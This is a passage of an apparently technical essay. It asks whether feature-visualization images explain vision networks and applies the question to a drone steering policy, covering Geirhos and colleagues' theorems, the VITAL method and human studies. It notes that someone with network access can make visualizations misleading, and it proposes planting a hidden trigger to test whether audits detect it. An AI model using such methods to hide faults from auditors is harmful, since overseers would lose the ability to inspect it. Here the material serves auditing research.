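They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten classes and one network. A synthetic image can differ from a photograph in most of its details and still exaggerate the right feature, as a caricature does, so a low score leaves open whether the cue in the image matters on real inputs. Showing that it does matter requires separate evidence, and even a high score would not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs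 always showed cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow in a meadow would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

One could run the same check on a drone policy by replacing photographs of the same class with frames for which the policy's most likely action is the same. The scores would be less stable because frames from the cube simulator share the same horizon, ground and sky whatever the drone does next, while photographs of a cat and an aeroplane have little in common. If r_same were 0.92 and r_diff 0.90, a change of 0.01 in r_syn would move the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, and a drone policy might have several such layers.

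### Two policies with the same best image

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could learn from a perfect search. In their theory, the user receives the exact images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with both values, and has to predict the output for some other image.

Consider a camera with two pixels, where L and R measure how dark the left and right of the view are on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are two invented policies:

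Policy A: probability of "left" = 0.1 + 0.79L + 0.01(1 − R)

Policy B: probability of "left" = 0.1 + 0.01L + 0.79(1 − R)

| View | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Dark on the left only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dark on the right only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dark on both sides | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Clear on both sides | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Policy A flies towards darkness on the left, while Policy B goes left whenever the right is clear. Class visualization gives exactly the same image of "left" for both, dark on the left and clear on the right. The image that makes "left" least likely is also the same for both. But the policies behave in opposite ways when both sides are dark, so anyone who uses the two images to predict the probability of "left" for that view must be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of the policies. Always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.4.

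In general, guessing that a new input's output is halfway between the highest and lowest outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For every network, there is another with the same two images and the same highest and lowest outputs for which the interpretation fails. The images cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's output will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

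That last question cannot be answered in general even if the user knows that the output only rises as pixels get brighter, or that it is a weighted sum of the pixels, as in the table. It becomes answerable if the output depends linearly on a single number, or if the user knows that the output cannot change quickly as the image changes. Ordinary classifiers have no such limit on how quickly their output changes. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an invisible change to a photograph of a lion made a network label it a library.

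These are worst cases, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces them. People beat chance in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, so their interpretations often fit the units that training had produced, but they could not tell in advance which units these were. The theorems also limit only what can be inferred from the images. A drone developer can run a frame that is dark on both sides through the policy and see whether the policy resembles A or B.

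Simpler units may be easier to understand, which might favour small policies. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps from a real photograph. People tended to understand a unit better when these turns were smaller (a correlation of −0.36). The straightness of the whole search path showed no such relation, and they call the evidence preliminary.

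Their work also matters to outside auditors, since they show that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### Replies to the criticism

The human experiments of 2020 and 2021 and the comparison inside GoogLeNet all used Olah and colleagues' method from 2017. Newer images are easier to recognise, so better image priors might solve the problem. VITAL, the distribution-matching method of Görgün and colleagues, should do better on a similarity check, but it optimises something close to what that check measures, so other evidence is needed as well. Their user study measured how easy the images were to interpret, not whether people could predict what the network would do.

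VITAL also has a drawback for steering. It compares two distributions by sorting the values in each feature map from lowest to highest, which discards their positions. Suppose a map that detects dark patches has one value for the left of the view and one for the right. A patch on the left gives (1, 0) and a patch on the right gives (0, 1), but sorting turns both into (0, 1). The method could therefore place the patch on either side in an image for "left" unless a later layer or another part of the procedure preserved position. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compared, including their own, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

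More varied examples also help. Borowski and colleagues found that people did better with nine references than with one, but the increase helped more with photographs than with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues saw no advantage over photographs even with nine varied synthetic images. Olah and colleagues recommend adding photographs to the synthetic images, but this did not raise accuracy in the covering task. Combining methods looks somewhat more promising. In the experiment with planted triggers, people did best when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the difference was not statistically significant.

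The most persuasive defence of synthetic images is that they can suggest what to test, even if they do not explain the network. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. If a researcher goes on to test the cue that an image suggests, a misleading image only wastes some effort. This defence does not apply when a developer finds nothing strange in the images and concludes that the policy is safe.

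### Adapting the tests to three actions

Most of the human experiments tested images for hidden units, whereas a drone's class images are for its outputs. This difference partly makes the drone's images easier to judge, because a developer knows what "left" means and can list sensible causes for it, but doesn't know in advance what a hidden unit should respond to. Casper and colleagues also found that images for the output were more useful than images for ten hidden units closely associated with it.

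Some of the human predictions are unnecessary for a small policy. People may struggle to predict how covering a patch of an image will affect one of the thousands of units in GoogLeNet, but a developer can cover each part of a drone's frame in turn and record the three action probabilities. People's predictions would still matter for judging the class images. A suitable study would show participants class images, recorded frames or nothing, then ask them for the most probable action in new scenes, including pale cubes and dark balls. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

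The patch search from the work on planted triggers would be easy to adapt too. Instead of computing a whole frame, the computer would look for a patch p that makes "left" likely on average when pasted into N recorded frames:

p* = arg max over p of (1/N) Σᵢ π(left | sᵢ with p pasted in)

Running a separate search for each fixed patch position would preserve the position information that steering depends on. A dark patch that worked on the left of hundreds of real frames would be better evidence than a dark area in one synthetic frame, because each real frame has its own horizon and ground. It would still not show whether a cube's shape matters.

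A developer could test whether class images can expose a fault by planting one. In the cube simulator, the developer could occasionally display a small white cross in the sky and reward the drone for going left whenever it appears. After checking that the policy had learned this, the developer would compute images for "left" and ask people to choose the trigger from eight options. About 12 or 13 out of 100 people would choose correctly by guessing. The study would need several triggers and separately trained policies, since a single image might happen to show its trigger unusually clearly. If most people missed the triggers, finding nothing suspicious in another policy's image would be poor evidence that the policy had no such fault.
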